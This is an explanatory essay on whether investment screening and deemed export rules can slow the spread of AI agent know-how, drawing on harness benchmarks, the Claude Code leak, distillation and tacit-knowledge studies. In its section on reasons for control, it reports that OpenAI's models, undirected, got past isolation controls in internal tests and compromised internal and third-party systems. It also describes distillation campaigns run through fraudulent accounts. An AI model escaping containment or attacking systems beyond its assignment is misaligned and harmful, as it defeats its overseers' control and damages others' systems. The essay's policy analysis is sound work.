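# Can investment screening and deemed export rules control the spread of AI agent know-how?

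## What AI agent know-how is and which laws reach it

Governments use investment screening and deemed export laws to keep technology from crossing borders in forms that customs officers cannot see. Investment screening lets a government review or ban a deal that would give foreigners a technology or help a rival build it. Deemed export rules treat showing a technology to a foreign national as sending it abroad. The United States and China are now applying such laws, in different ways, to artificial intelligence, including AI agents.

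An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Know-how is the knowledge a team needs to build good agents, whether it is in documents, code or people's heads. It is separate from the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A company can have excellent agent know-how without having any weights, because it can rent a model from someone else.

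### One task through the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or continue a task from one call to the next. Engineers add software that does these things, which they call scaffolding or a harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that the term has no settled definition. Some authors use "scaffold" for the parts that engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, but in working systems the two overlap, and the words can serve as synonyms. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the harness from the model in the documentation for its coding agent, quoted in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026): "Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it."

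*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. Codex builds a long prompt for the model that contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working folder and, at the end, the user's request.

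The model's first reply is a tool call, a request to run the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The model can then use the file's text to choose a next step, such as a command that edits the file. This loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, reporting that the diagram has been added. In Bolin's example, the user then objects that the diagram lacks a bike shed, so Codex sends the whole history again with the complaint at the end.

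Most jobs are longer than this. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) reports that a typical task took about 50 tool calls at Manus, an agent company that Meta later bought in a deal that China reversed. Each call lengthens the prompt, and a model can accept only so much text at once, so somebody has to decide what the agent keeps. Codex replaces its history with a shorter one when the history passes a set size. Manus drops the contents of a web page but keeps its address so that the agent can fetch the page again.

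A harness consists largely of decisions like these. Gertler and colleagues sort them into eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox that isolates the agent from other systems, permissions, checks and logs, and a way to restart a run after a fault. The decisions matter a good deal, since the same model solved 2% of the tasks on one coding test in one harness and 12% in another.

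### The five forms of know-how

Source code is the most complete written record of a harness. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, around 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the leak included no model weights but could let a competitor work out how the harness functions and improve its own products. VentureBeat reported that thousands of developers were analysing copies within hours. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool on purpose.

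Written designs and prompts are shorter and often more useful to a newcomer. Ji's public essay on Manus gives design rules and the reasons for them. One rule is to keep the start of the prompt the same from call to call so that the model provider can reuse earlier computation. With the Claude model Ji cites, reused text cost a tenth of the normal price. Another rule is to leave failed actions in the prompt, because the model is then less likely to repeat them. Anthropic has also publicly described a design in which one agent plans, a second builds and a third evaluates the result.

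The third form consists of records of agent runs, test suites and training environments. They belong together because the same materials can be used for several purposes. An environment, in the definition published by AI Engineer, is a harness together with tasks and rewards. Developers can use it to test an agent, generate training examples or train a model directly on the rewards for its attempts. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call such environments central to how leading labs train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

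Know-how also includes engineers' skill, much of it tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down and pass on mainly by working together. Ji's team rebuilt its framework four times and jokingly called its method "Stochastic Graduate Descent", meaning manual search, fiddling with prompts and educated guesses. Readers of the essay can learn the rules that survived, but they don't gain the team's feel for which idea to try next or its memory of the many designs that failed.

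The last form is the behaviour of a hosted service. Customers can question an agent or a model and collect its answers without seeing any code. Training another model on those answers to copy part of the original's ability is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of the traffic targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these labs, and it traced the accounts with data that outsiders do not have. Its account still shows in some detail how a service's abilities can be copied without access to its files.

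A hypothetical company, Pellworth, illustrates the legal questions. It is a San Francisco start-up with forty engineers, and its agent finds and repairs security holes in customers' software. Pellworth rents its model from a large lab, so it holds no model weights. Two of its engineers are Chinese citizens, one on a temporary work visa and the other a US permanent resident with a green card.

| Form of know-how | What Pellworth has | How a rival abroad could get it |
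|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program that runs the loop, the sandbox and the permission checks | A leak or a copied repository |
| Written designs and prompts | Design notes and the standing instructions for the model | An e-mail or a blog post |
| Run records, tests and environments | Logs of past repairs, and 5,000 deliberately broken programs with automatic checks | The sale or theft of a data set |
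| Skill of engineers | Forty people who know what worked and what failed | A conversation or a new job |
| Behaviour of the hosted service | An agent that customers use over the internet | A customer account |

### Four legal tools and what sets them off

Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. The US rules for civilian items with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" counts as an export, so e-mailing a file does too. Whether the sender needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November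 2026 BIS removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, which was part of a January 2025 rule that the government had already declined to enforce. The interim final rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. BIS (2026) said the requirement was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing limits. It applies to the chips on which agents run, not to Pellworth's designs.

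Deemed export rules belong to the same regulations but apply even when nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under *§ 734.15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a conversation or a look at a screen can be a release. Object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, is exempt from this part of the definition. BIS's *Deemed exports* adds that the rules do not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. If Pellworth's source code needed a licence for China, the company would need one before the engineer on the work visa opened the repository, but the colleague with the green card could read the code without one.

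Inbound screening looks at foreign investment in a country's companies. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews purchases that could give a foreigner control of a US business. In some cases it also reviews smaller stakes in businesses that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Most filings are voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) explains, but the committee can look into an unreported deal at any time. Filing can become compulsory when the US business makes a critical technology that is subject to export controls, so leaving a technology off the export control list can also weaken screening. Buying Pellworth would be the most thorough way for a rival to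 get its know-how, because a single contract would bring the code, the notes, the test programs and the service, along with as many of the forty engineers as chose to stay.

Outbound screening applies to a country's own money going into foreign companies. The US rules apply when a US person invests in a foreign firm that works on a listed technology. Depending on the technology, the investor must notify the Treasury or stay out of the deal. Money is only part of the concern. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule from October, refers to the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment, which would include managerial advice and introductions to skilled people. The proposal would bar US investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment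 Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). This rule would affect Pellworth only as an investor, for example if it wanted a stake in a similar start-up in Shenzhen.

A foreign customer with an ordinary Pellworth account triggers neither kind of screening, because the customer has not bought any part of the company or invested in it. The customer also receives no source code, so export law could apply only to the answers the customer receives, if it applies at all.

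### Reasons to slow the spread, and reasons not to

The most immediate reason to control AI agent know-how is the risk of cyber attacks. An agent that can find a software vulnerability in order to fix it can also find it for an attacker. Gertler and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models, with no attacker directing them, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to third parties.

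The US outbound programme grew out of an effort to deny China and other adversaries investment that could add to their military power, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. Anthropic argues that models copied through distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could end up in military, intelligence and surveillance systems.

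Anthropic says it supports export controls to help maintain America's lead in AI. It also has a commercial interest in controls on its competitors, so its security arguments should be checked against other evidence, though they may still be right.

However, safety knowledge is also know-how, and much of it is in the harness. After the July incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily its models attack systems outside their assignment. In preliminary experiments, running the models with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research set-up could reduce that tendency by more than a factor of 100. Gertler and colleagues caution that the figure is OpenAI's own and applies to that one test. Even a much smaller effect would give a government some reason to want foreign developers to know how to build such a harness, because a badly contained agent in another country can break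 into computers anywhere. But lawmakers would find it hard to separate safety knowledge from knowledge that makes agents more capable, because the two share files. Pellworth's permission checks and sandbox, for example, are in the same repository as the planning loop that makes its agent good at finding security holes.

### What it would mean for a control to work

A control can succeed in four different ways, and a law that fails by one measure may do well by another.

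Delaying a rival's access to knowledge is worth less the faster that knowledge ages, and harnesses age fast. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives two reasons: newer models do unaided what older ones needed scaffolding for, and labs increasingly train a model with a particular harness in the loop, so that the two fit each other. In an example from Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up jobs too early as it neared its context limit, and engineers changed the harness to compensate. A fix like this is worth copying only while models have the fault. A six-month delay might use up most of its value, whereas Pellworth's 5,000 broken programs would probably still be useful to a rival who got them a year late.

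Denial is stricter because it means the rival does not get the knowledge at all, or not while it matters. By the Congressional Research Service's count, presidents have prohibited 11 foreign transactions on CFIUS's advice or after its review, and two of those orders were never enforced. Blocking the purchase of a company keeps its know-how from the buyer only if the buyer cannot then hire the engineers, read the published designs or open an account.

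A government may settle for learning who is acquiring what. The Treasury received about 100 notifications from investors in the first 21 months or so of the outbound programme, and says it has also been watching for deals that went unreported. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that the new proposal signals to markets that Washington is tracking where American capital goes and what it helps to build.

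Bargaining power is the hardest of the four to measure. A government that can stop a deal can also set conditions for approving it. CFIUS attached conditions to 25 of the cases companies put before it in 2025, and at the end of that year it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions of this kind. When President Trump reversed an order that had barred Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, the accompanying agreement gave the US government certain rights in U.S. Steel. A government bargaining with a rival state could offer a licence or the lifting of a ban.

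These aims can conflict. When the Treasury prohibits investments in a technology that investors previously only had to report, it may deny access to that technology, but it stops receiving notifications about those investments.

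## How much know-how adds to an agent and how fast it spreads

Controls on know-how can delay a rival only if the know-how makes a real difference and the rival cannot soon copy it or develop it independently. Researchers have measured the difference fairly well for harnesses by running the same model in several of them. The evidence on how fast know-how spreads is more mixed: some copies with known dates, one large leak, a few figures on distillation, and regular estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones.

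### The same model in different harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real problem from an open-source software project, and the agent must write a fix that passes the project's tests. They ran each pairing twice, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal harness does little more than pass text between the model and its tools, and it never retries a failed tool call or shortens the history. The full harness does both, and also checks each step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state when a run goes wrong.

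Two of the models were GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Share of tasks solved | Minimal harness | Full harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 | 2.5 points | −2.0 points | |

The full harness adds an average of 10.75 points over the minimal one across the two models. Using the American model, GPT-5.4, instead of GLM-5.1 adds an average of 0.25 points across the two harnesses. GLM-5.1 gains 4.5 points more from the full harness than GPT-5.4 does, enough to put it ahead when both use that harness. A developer with GLM-5.1 and the full harness would beat one with GPT-5.4 and the minimal harness by 10.5 points.

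These numbers overstate the harness's effect. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so switching between them could not change much, and a lead of 2.5 points is only five more successes in 200 attempts. The minimal harness is also cruder than anything a serious company would use. Their third harness, which has retries and a compressed history but lacks the step-by-step checks, is a fairer starting point. Moving from it to the full harness adds 9.0 points for GLM-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and just 1.5 for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

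The model matters far more when the models are further apart. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports that SWE-agent, an open harness, scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released those models about seven months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5 points a month. At that pace, the 10.75 points from the harness equal about three months of model progress. The conversion is rough because the scores come from different selections of tasks, but it suggests that a good harness is no more than a useful head start.

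Public leaderboards show larger effects, though they are harder to interpret. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed 254 entries to SWE-bench without running any models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 Verified tasks. They fitted a simple statistical model to a connected part of the data and found a gap of 37.6 points between the best and worst harnesses and 47.9 between the best and worst models. But different teams built these entries, and a team with a good harness may also have spent more time and money on everything else.

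The Holistic Agent Leaderboard partly solves that problem by running everything on shared infrastructure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a small version of SWE-bench Verified when run in SWE-agent, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. A harness written for the job can evidently double a score, but how much the harness matters varies by task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's data to measure how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for a test of reproducing scientific code and 0.15 for a test of web browsing, where the plausible range ran from almost zero to 0.58.

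Small tests can exaggerate how much know-how adds to an agent. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a change of harness moved GPT-4o's score on a 15-task customer-service test by 0.267, or four tasks. Simply repeating a run could shift the score by two tasks.

Evidence is mixed on whether harnesses matter less as models improve. In the entries that Liu and colleagues studied, one commercial harness led SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the effect of harnesses would shrink as models improved, but the prediction failed when tested with three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, by 14 points,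 or by 28 when Starace excluded attempts spoiled by a software fault. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. Part of these gaps may come from the tools, because the simplest harness had different ones from the other two.

### What a private harness adds to a public one

A rival who cannot get a company's harness will still download or build another. The effect of a control therefore depends on how much better the company's harness is than the rival's best alternative, and this advantage looks much smaller than the advantage of having a harness over having none.

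METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, directly tested how much know-how adds to an agent. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses on time horizon, the length of software task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a loop that takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has the model rate them before it takes one.

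Neither product had a clear advantage. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. The agents worked alone in these tests, whereas both products are mostly meant for work with a person who checks in and corrects them, so the result is weak evidence of how pleasant or productive they are in daily use. It is more relevant to autonomous agents, which worry governments most.

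Other comparisons find a modest gap. The survey compares Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, with 77.6% in OpenHands, an open harness. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures are 76.2% and 74.2%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 tasks that involved rerunning the code behind scientific papers. Opus 4.5 solved 35 in Claude Code and 32 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, a difference that could easily be luck. GPT-5.4 solved 37 in Codex but only 20 in CORE-Agent, another harness in the study. That gap is much too big to be luck, but OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, so anyone can use the better harness.

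Chinese models also do well in American harnesses. *AgencyBench* (2026) moved models from its own harness to the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for developers, and tested them on ten scenarios. GLM-4.6 improved by 10.6% and MiniMax-M2 by 8.6%. *AgencyBench* suggests that their developers may have trained them to work in that kit. If so, these companies both read Anthropic's design and built it into their models.

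### Open copies and the Claude Code leak

Much agent know-how spreads because its owners give it away. OpenHands, OpenCode, SWE-agent and the Codex command-line tool are free to download, and US export rules mostly don't apply to published code. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, and OpenAI adopted it about four months later. Companies have good reason to share a standard like this, because it lets tool makers write one connection instead of many.

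When a company keeps its product closed, others still copy the general design quickly. Manus launched in March 2025, and within days developers from the open-source project MetaGPT released OpenManus. They said the first prototype took three hours. A month earlier, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had given itself 24 hours to reproduce Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches. The copy, which ran on a model rented from OpenAI, answered 55% of the GAIA questions correctly, compared with 67% for the original.

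A day's work thus achieved most of the performance, and the last 12 points were the hard part. Meta still agreed to buy Manus at the end of that year, so OpenManus had not made the company worthless. A prototype reproduces the loop and the tools, but it lacks the many small repairs that Ji's team at Manus made over four rebuilds and the customers whose failed tasks showed what needed repairing.

Software can now do some of that repair work too. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that studies records of a harness's runs and then rewrites the harness automatically. The system raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. A developer with such a system and enough computing power needs another company's engineers or notes less.

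A closed harness became public all at once in March 2026, when Claude Code's source was exposed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed on 31 March that version 2.1.88 came with a source map, a debugging file that turns the compressed program back into readable code. Shou posted the finding on X. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then users had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

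Anthropic used copyright law to request takedowns of more than 8,100 repositories, according to *Undercover mode, decoy tools, and a 3,167-line function* (2026), a post by a developer who read the code. Other developers were already rewriting the program. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Unintentionally Reveals Claude Code Source Code in Security Breach* mentions Claw Code, a version in Python and Rust that one developer reportedly began within hours. A rewrite keeps the design but drops the original text, so a copyright claim against it is much harder to win. Within 24 hours, criminals were also using fake copies of the code to spread password-stealing malware, according to the security company Trend Micro.

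The benefit to competitors is less clear. The code showed how Claude Code handles permissions and coordinates several agents, along with features Anthropic had not released. That could save a competitor some design work. But a month before the leak, METR's tests found no sign that Opus 4.5 worked better on its own with Claude Code than with a simple public loop, so the leak probably did little to help anyone build a more capable autonomous agent.

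### Distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can transfer skills that an agent's code doesn't contain. When a model decides which file to open or how to recover from an error, its answer reflects some of the skill its developer paid to train into it. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million distillation exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Whether the law treats access through a customer account as an export is a separate question.

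The best public measure of what distillation can do comes from DeepSeek, which used it openly on its own models. In January 2025 the company trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its large R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers, and that version solved 47.0%. Learning from a stronger model's answers was thus cheaper and better than trial and error, at least in mathematics and at that size.

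This matters most to companies that are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies like these two can't afford as many failed experiments, and answers from a stronger model let them skip some.

But a copied model may be weak wherever the copier had few good answers to learn from. The US and British governments' testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading models at attacking software. On one test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41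 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. This is plausible because the public versions of the US models have safeguards, which the institutes switched off for the test, so customers would have found few working attacks to copy. Kimi K3's developers may equally have put less effort into this skill.

American companies have also tried to spoil the data used for distillation. According to the developer's post on the Claude Code leak, the source code contained decoy tools for this purpose. Anyone who read the leaked code could learn to filter out the decoys.

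### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the lag are based on the date when a leading model first reached a follower's score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applies this method to a general index of ability, and Epoch AI has its own index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most useful of these for agents, because it covers long attacks that a model must plan and carry out unaided.

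| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, November 2026 | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023, general index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several kinds of test, April 2026 | About 8 months |
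| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated cyber attacks | Just under 7 months |

The lowest figure, 64 days, is the time between Claude Fable 5.1 setting a score and Kimi K3.1 Pro matching it. It may understate the leading labs' advantage, because Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and those labs may have reached the same level earlier in private. The figure also grows until the next release, and by 3 December it stood at 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a general index is a poor measure of its cyber skills, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working attacks, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

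The lag is longer on longer tasks. AISI's main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of about seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few such simulations. Developers tend to rate their own models more favorably than outside testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

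Even so, the lag has been shrinking. AISI measured a gap in cyber skills of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and it now measures 4 to 7 months. Anthropic and OpenAI then jumped ahead in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which explains much of Kimi K3's poor result in July. By late September, a Chinese model was closing the gap again. Anthropic's security researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), ran 100 tasks from an internal test of breaking into programs. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. On that test, a Chinese lab had gained a rare skill within about six months of Mythos Preview's release.

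Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Whatever its size, the lag has several causes, including chips and money as well as know-how, so even a perfect control on know-how would affect only part of it.

### Whether the valuable part is now secret

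There is a good argument that open frameworks and leaked code are weak evidence of whether know-how can be contained, because the most valuable know-how may now lie in how labs train models. Harnesses are easy to copy, but how well a harness works depends on the model inside it, and labs now make models better at agent work by training them in private environments. Customers never see those environments, the records of training runs or the methods for using them to improve a model.

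Some evidence suggests that know-how in training models adds more to an agent than know-how in building harnesses. Changing the model inside SWE-agent added 24 points, far more than switching from a good public harness to a private one adds. Anthropic probably would not have discussed spending so heavily on environments if free ones worked as well. Moonshot's latest model is in the same size class as Kimi K3 and, Maier reports, differs mainly in its later training, which used much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

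But Moonshot is one of the companies that secrecy would have to hold back, and it evidently has its own environments and methods. *Kimi K3*, an analysis in the Interconnects newsletter, describes Moonshot's model as the work of a lab scaling up known ingredients, including data, tools and environments. Much of this know-how is published. *FACET* (2026) presents a way to generate command-line tasks for training agents. It cites several earlier published methods and uses Harbor, a shared format for packaging tasks and collecting runs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) covers the training data for such agents. Some run records are public too. Kapoor and Stroebl released all the logs from their leaderboard, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls.

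An earlier case shows how long a secret training method can keep a developer ahead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek's R1 matched it 130 days later, by Raschka's count, and DeepSeek then published its own method. Knowing that the approach worked was probably a large part of what DeepSeek needed, and OpenAI could not have kept that secret while selling the product.

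If private environments gave a lasting advantage, the lag should be widest on long agent tasks and should grow as labs spend more on those environments. In AISI's results, the lag is widest on long agent tasks, but it did not grow, at least up to the summer of 2026. My reading would change if the leaders' jump in April turned out to be the start of a trend, though GLM-5.3's result in September is some evidence against that.

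Pellworth's 5,000 deliberately broken programs show that secrecy still gives some advantage. No rule on transfers would stop a rival from making its own set by a published method, but the rival would have to pay for the computing and the engineers' time, and find out by trial which programs are useful for training a model. Stealing or buying the finished set would save it that work. Lawmakers could at least describe such a set in a licensing rule, since it consists of files that one company holds, whereas the design of a good harness is already on thousands of computers.

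## Knowledge that moves with people

The judgement of the engineers who chose Pellworth's broken programs would be much harder to describe in a licensing rule than the programs themselves. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how such skills spread, mostly in physics laboratories and weapons programmes. They found that people with only written instructions often fail, even at tasks that look simple, and that those who succeed have usually had contact with someone who could already do the job.

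### Skills that did not travel on paper

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the example of cyclists, who stay upright by steering along curves that depend on their speed and how far the bicycle leans. A physicist can write down the formula, but cyclists don't know it, and learning it would not help them ride. Polanyi argued from such examples and did not measure how much tacit knowledge slows the spread of a technology.

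In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He later interviewed staff at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on.

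Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories with working lasers had all learned from another laboratory, through visits, phone calls or new staff. Four of the twelve links he mapped between laboratories involved a person moving for a long period.

Part of the trouble was that the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of a circuit diagram that shows a capacitor connected to an electrode, but not how long the lead between them can be. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, but those who had only the diagram naturally put it on the bench, and the longer lead stopped the laser from working. The experts could also be too strict. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the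 exact curves the source laboratory had supplied, while an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Collins also recorded that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced version of the laser. This weakens the case for secrecy, because a skilled team already working on the same problem may need very little from the leader.

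The longest delay Collins documented was in repeating a measurement on sapphire. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in the crystal, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western laboratories repeated the result only in 1999, about 20 years later. He attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Distrust also grew between the two sides. A *Nature* editorial, *A little knowledge* (2014), called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

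Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked how much such knowledge matters in nuclear weapons design. For a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers had programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world, but they still relied on experience to decide which predictions to trust. They thought a new designer with a background in the right physics needed five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't.

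The history of the Soviet bomb also suggests that tacit knowledge matters. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. But as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the time taken is a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

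They also give other reasons for caution. Some of the designers' testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress how much they learned from tests. Countries that developed the bomb later mostly had little contact with earlier programmes, yet their first tests all seem to have worked. These countries knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how hard it was to build, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power.

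Biological weapons programmes offer more evidence of failure. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that development was slow and expensive and rarely produced what was expected, however much the sponsors spent. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and searched archives. Her evidence came from the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, according to Adalja's (2015) review, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*

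*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that covert weapons programmes struggled more than others because hiding the work restricts how knowledge spreads. An AI company that divided its staff into sealed teams to protect its methods would probably have a similar problem.

### Whether building agents is like building lasers

Harnesses are easier to copy than lasers. Collins heard of a British group that built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. A copy of the Codex repository behaves like the original because it is the same program. Testing a change to a harness also takes few resources, so a team without a teacher can try a hundred versions. This helps explain how OpenManus's developers could build a prototype in three hours with no help from Manus.

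Training a model is closer to the nuclear case. Large training runs are so expensive that even a rich company can afford only a few. Weapons designers complained that a test showed only the combined result of everything that had happened in the explosion, and that several theories could fit it. Similarly, a model's test score shows developers whether the model got better, but often not which of many changes to the data or rewards was responsible.

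Much of an experienced engineer's value lies in judgement about evaluation and failure. She may suspect that a rising score means the model is exploiting a flaw in the test, or that a method that worked on a small model will fail on a large one. She also remembers what her team tried and abandoned, which companies rarely publish. This knowledge is most valuable to a developer with little computing power for repeating those failures.

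Software may take over some of this skill. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, she thinks AI does not remove the skill barrier in biology, because new tools need expertise of their own. Agent developers have an advantage over biologists here because their work already happens on a computer. The system that rewrote a harness from records of its own runs did work that Ji's team at Manus had done by hand, but it still needed people to choose a test worth doing well on.

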